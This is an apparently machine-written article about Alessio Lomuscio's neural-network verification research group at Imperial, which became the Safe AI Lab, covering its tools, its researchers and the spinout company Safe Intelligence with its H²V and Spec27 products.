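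The group has responded by writing more realistic specifications. Independent changes to every pixel are a poor model of what happens to a camera. In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues describe how a verifier can handle changes in brightness or contrast, or uneven lighting across an image. The engineer puts a layer that applies the change in front of the network, then verifies the enlarged network as usual. At the same conference in 2025, Brückner and Lomuscio presented a method for convolutional perturbations, such as blur, in which each pixel's new value depends on its neighbours.

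Verification software may also not match the mathematics it implements. Henriksen and Lomuscio acknowledged in 2020 that VeriNet, Neurify and Marabou were not sound for floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use. They knew of no case where this had mattered for robustness, but they did find a bug in Neurify that could have produced wrong answers for convolutional networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) raises the same concern about verifiers in general, since bugs can make them unsound, so users who rely on a "verified" result are also relying on the software being correct.

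Computing time is the most persistent limit. In the worst case, VeriNet has to explore 2ᴺ branches for a network with N ReLU units, which is infeasible even for small networks unless good bounds settle most of the units early. That is why DeepSplit could be much faster than nnenum but prove little more. The problem remains, and Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) write in *NNV3* that exact analysis can become intractable for large networks. As a fallback, their tool can sample inputs and give a probabilistic guarantee, which is weaker than a proof.

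Lomuscio's group has mostly tried to compute the bounds with less computation or make them tighter. It has worked on incomplete methods, which can handle larger networks but may leave a case undecided, and has sped up the calculations inside complete verifiers. Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues worked on back-substitution, which computes tight bounds by working backwards from a layer to the input. At each layer, their method checks which units are already certain to be on or off and drops them from the rest of the calculation without loosening the bounds.

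They tested this on image networks with up to 21.8 million parameters. It saved up to 40 per cent on large networks, such as ResNet18 and ResNet34, but little or nothing on small ones. That saving helps anyone who runs thousands of these calculations, but the computation needed for a complete proof still grows just as steeply.

### Recent research and the released tools

In 2025 the group's work on agents regained the capabilities it had given up when it moved from MCMAS to neural networks. Hosseini and colleagues verified systems of several neural agents with memory, in environments that are unpredictable and only partly visible to the agents, against specifications that can cover runs of unlimited length. They proved that no algorithm can settle every such case, so they developed three procedures that each settle some.

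The small network from before can illustrate these procedures if each output y becomes the next input x. One procedure unrolls the system and checks a fixed number of steps. Another looks for an invariant, a set of states that the system can't leave. After one step x is between 0 and 0.5, and any input in that range gives an output in the same range, so x never exceeds 0.5 again. The third looks for a loop. Starting from 0.1, x goes to 0.4 and back to 0.1, repeating for ever, which disproves any claim that x must eventually fall below 0.05.

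Hosseini and colleagues solved the resulting constraints by combining bound propagation, MILP and adaptive splitting, techniques the group had developed for single networks. On simulated control tasks and games, their method was faster than the previous best in every comparison, by up to ten times. It was also the first to verify specifications about runs of unlimited length on these tasks. A person still has to describe the network's environment in linear inequalities, or approximate it in that form.

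In 2025 and 2026 the group also extended its research to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and to multimodal models, which combine kinds of data such as images and text. Its released software is well behind this research. The neural network tools listed on SAIL's software page are Venus, NSVerify, RNSVerify and the two versions of VenMAS, which date from 2018 to 2021 and handle feed-forward ReLU networks, recurrent networks and agents built from them. The page lists no tool for language models and no longer lists VeriNet.

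## Who did the work, and how did the group become the Safe AI Lab?

Lomuscio's students and postdoctoral researchers did much of the work behind these tools. The group's research on neural networks began with a master's-level project that Lalit Maganti did at Imperial under Lomuscio's supervision, before the 2017 paper on reachability. In *Verification of feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Maganti wrote that formal verification had been "conspicuously absent" from research on neural networks and that serious work had only just started.

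### Panagiotis Kouvaros

Kouvaros best connects the two halves of the group's history, because he worked on swarms of any size and then on neural networks. He studied computer engineering at the University of Patras and took a master's degree at Imperial in 2011, with a thesis on logic. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his PhD under Lomuscio to 2016. He lectured at the University of Cyprus in 2017, then worked at Imperial on the DARPA project, as a research associate from 2018 to 2022 and a research fellow until 2023. Since then he has been an assistant professor at the University of Limassol in Cyprus.

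He also applied parameterised verification beyond robots, working with Ioana Boureanu and Lomuscio on cryptographic protocols, where an attacker can open any number of sessions at once and replay messages from one in another. Other papers dealt with swarms whose members have different roles, and with the rules by which a swarm reaches a shared opinion.

Some systems have no cutoff, which could have been a serious problem for this approach. Kouvaros, in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2023), argues that this seldom matters in practice. The systems without a cutoff that he and Lomuscio found often involve loops whose number of iterations depends on the number of agents, which he considers impractical. His argument is reasonable, but it rests on the systems that people have examined so far.

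Kouvaros helped devise the dependency analysis in Venus, a tool for verifying neural networks. He writes that in four years Venus went from verifying networks with a few thousand nodes to verifying networks with millions. The larger ones included systems that Boeing had developed for detecting objects, assisting with landing and estimating an aircraft's position and orientation. The number of nodes is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, though, since a large network can be easy if the permitted changes to its input are tiny.

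He also supervised work on both subjects. In 2019 he and Lomuscio supervised one student project on swarms and another on image-recognition networks. In 2022 they supervised Hao Huang's project on sound interval arithmetic for graphics processors, a subject directly relevant to the rounding errors that Henriksen and Lomuscio had acknowledged in VeriNet two years earlier.

Kouvaros ended his 2023 overview with plans to verify systems with any number of agents, each containing a neural network. He published a paper on this in 2024 with Elena Botoeva and a third co-author, according to the publication list in the University of Limassol's *Dr Panagiotis Kouvaros*. By then he had left Imperial, and Lomuscio was not a co-author.

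He still works with Lomuscio. Cyprus Mail's *UoL academic's research paper accepted at prestigious AI conference* (2025) reported that his latest paper, the one on back-substitution, significantly improved the scalability of verification. "Significantly" is fair only for the large networks in the paper's tests.

### Patrick Henriksen

Henriksen joined the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT) as a doctoral student in its 2019–2020 intake. He arrived with little research experience. STAI CDT's *Patrick Henriksen* mentions a master's thesis and two summer internships, at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the Norwegian Computing Center. His paper with Lomuscio on VeriNet came out in 2020.

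Henriksen later tried to make verification easier by changing the network instead of the verifier. STAI CDT's *Patrick Henriksen presents paper, 'Verification-friendly Networks'* (2023) describes small adjustments to a network's design and training that greatly reduce the computation needed to verify it. The paper's title refers to parametric ReLUs. When its input z is negative, a parametric ReLU outputs z times a learned slope, whereas a standard ReLU outputs 0.

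This can narrow the gap between the two lines that VeriNet draws around an undecided unit. If the learned slope is 0.5, the bend in the unit's graph is half as sharp and the gap is half as wide for the same range of z, so fewer cases need splitting. The drawback is that the network must be trained this way, so the method doesn't help with one already in use.

His thesis, *Robust Neural Networks: Verification, Training, and Repair*, also proposed a way to correct unwanted behaviour after training. In December, STAI CDT (2023) announced that he was its first graduate and had started full-time work at Safe Intelligence, the company Lomuscio had launched from Imperial.

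### Co-authors and current staff

Several other people made important contributions, though co-writing a paper with Lomuscio doesn't make someone a member of his group. Franco Raimondi and Hongyang Qu worked with him on MCMAS. Edoardo Pirovano worked on swarms with faulty agents. In 2018 he, Kouvaros and Lomuscio produced a method that computes the highest proportion of faulty agents a system can tolerate, instead of checking a proportion chosen in advance.

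Michael Akintunde and Botoeva worked with Kouvaros and Lomuscio on agents that contain neural networks. They proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such agents will ever reach a given state, so they limited the question to a fixed number of steps. Even the limited question takes a lot of computation, because an unpredictable environment allows many different runs. They split the MILP problem so that a computer can check separate runs in parallel, and this often finds a bug after only a few steps. Kouvaros describes the research as work done within the group, which is some evidence that Akintunde and Botoeva belonged to it but doesn't establish what posts they held.

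Francesco Belardinelli wrote a 2017 paper with Kouvaros and Lomuscio on agents that handle structured data. He is now a senior lecturer at Imperial with his own research group, according to FMAI Lab's *Current members*. That page also lists him as deputy director of the doctoral centre, a post Lomuscio held when the centre opened.

As of January 2026, Lomuscio's team list named four research staff: Abdelrahman Hekal, Milan Rakic, Sherwin Varghese and Yanghao Zhang. Varghese is also a doctoral student. According to his 2025 participant profile, he works on making formal verification practical for systems that analyse video.

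### From VAS to SAIL

The group was still called Verification of Autonomous Systems in 2023, when Kouvaros thanked it by that name in his overview. The earliest dated use of the name Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL) seems to be in the lab's *PhD Openings*, an advertisement for two research posts that was online by 21 November 2024 and had a closing date of 8 December. The group therefore probably changed its name between 2023 and late 2024.

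The group dropped its old name gradually. Varghese's profile listed him in SAIL by June 2025, but the VAS group's software page was still online under the old name that September. The notice about Lomuscio's 2018 Academy chair on SAIL's website isn't good evidence that the new name is much older, because the name doesn't appear in the notice and the group could easily have moved it from the earlier site.

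The group doesn't seem to have announced a reason for the change. The most likely reason is that "verification of autonomous systems" had become too narrow. In an undated biography from King's College London, Lomuscio says that the group develops methods for the formal verification of autonomous and multi-agent systems. The 2024 job advertisement adds "robustification", which means making a model less sensitive to disturbances in its input. The current home page of the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab lists formal guarantees as only one of the lab's tasks. It also includes conversational assistants and business agents, which few people would call autonomous systems in the sense that a submarine or a swarm is.

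The new name described changes that had already begun. Henriksen's 2023 thesis covered training and repair as well as verification, and the doctoral centre and Lomuscio's company both had "safe" in their names before the group did. Much also stayed the same. The old software page and the new home page offer the same three tools, MCMAS, Venus and VeriNet, although SAIL's separate software page omits VeriNet.

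### Safe Intelligence

Lomuscio launched Safe Intelligence in 2021 to turn the department's verification techniques into a commercial product, according to Silverman in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*. The company sells command-line tools and a platform for checking neural networks and decision trees that work with images or tables of data. If a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, for example, the company says its software can find combinations of small changes to an application that would wrongly reverse the decision, and can then make the model more robust. Its other target industries include aviation and robotics.

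On 20 February 2025, Amadeus Capital Partners announced in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI* that the company had raised £4.15 million in seed funding. This is more than three times the ten-year value of Lomuscio's Academy chair. Amadeus led the round, joined by OTB Ventures and Vsquared Ventures. Vsquared was already an investor, so the company must have had some outside money before then.

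Lomuscio is the chief technology officer and has kept his professorship. Steven Willmott, who had led product and engineering at the company, became chief executive around the time of the announcement. He has a PhD in AI and had previously founded 3scale, which made software for managing the interfaces between programs and was later bought by Red Hat.

Several of Lomuscio's colleagues have worked there. Kouvaros joined as verification lead in 2022, while still employed at Imperial. He writes that his work implements several core parts of the company's verification engine. His University of Limassol profile lists him as a co-founder, but Imperial and Amadeus name only Lomuscio as founder, so it isn't clear whether Kouvaros had a formal role in founding the company or just joined early.

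*Making AI safe and secure*, a copy of the company's team page hosted on an unrelated website in April 2026, lists Kouvaros as principal research scientist. It also lists Benedikt Brückner, a co-author of the back-substitution paper, and Yanghao Zhang. It doesn't list Henriksen, who may have left. Zhang was on Lomuscio's list of university staff three months earlier, so either he had moved, he held both jobs, or one of the lists was out of date. The copy is weak evidence for any of this because it wasn't on the company's own site.

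People work on both sides, but neither Silverman's article nor the Amadeus announcement describes how Lomuscio and Imperial separate the company's work from the lab's. The lab releases its tools under open-source licences, while Amadeus Capital Partners' *Safe Intelligence* calls the company's technology "patent-pending". Imperial may well have ownership rules, as universities usually do for spinouts, but these accounts don't show who owns which results.

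### Larger models and weaker guarantees

The company's recent research shows that handling larger models requires trade-offs. One of its methods, H²V, checks whether rotating, scaling or shifting an image changes a classifier's answer. Such a change alters nearly every pixel, but a few numbers can describe it. H²V runs a single winding curve through the possible combinations of those numbers, then searches along the curve for one that changes the classifier's answer. It tests points on the curve and rules out the stretches between them using a limit on how quickly the network's output can change.

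*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (2025) acknowledges that H²V's search could settle on something that only looks like the worst case, and so classify a network as robust when it isn't. The paper gives conditions under which the method is sound and reports no wrong answers on a large set of benchmarks, though the benchmark results don't prove that the method is always correct.

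In return, H²V can handle very large networks. Safe Intelligence has validated image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, according to a company profile published with *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF* (2026), a talk by its engineer Cichra. That is about fourteen times the size of the largest network in the back-substitution tests, although those tests changed the images in different ways.

The company has had to make a bigger compromise with language models. In February 2025 it expected some of its techniques to apply to them eventually. About a year later, Willmott wrote in *Spec27* that formal verification techniques developed for images and tables "don't translate well". The models and the range of possible inputs are enormous, and a tiny change in wording can produce a very different answer. Customers also often have no access to the model's weights, which a verifier needs to turn the model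 into inequalities.

The company's answer is Spec27, which it released in early access in 2026. A customer writes a specification for an AI agent, and the software generates test cases from it. *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With A Brain the Size of A Planet* (Willmott, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that must never offer a discount above 10 per cent. The specification can also include company vocabulary, so that the software doesn't swap "gross profit" for "gross sales" when it rewords a question. It can also state how many typing errors the agent should cope with.

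Spec27 tests agents rather than formally verifying them, so it can miss a question that gets a customer a 15 per cent discount. Willmott admits that it is "pretty hard" to test for sure that an agent never breaks a rule.

In November 2026, the company profile still listed Lomuscio as chief technology officer and Willmott as chief executive. It described Spec27 as an addition to the formal verification products, which the company continues to offer for images and tabular data.
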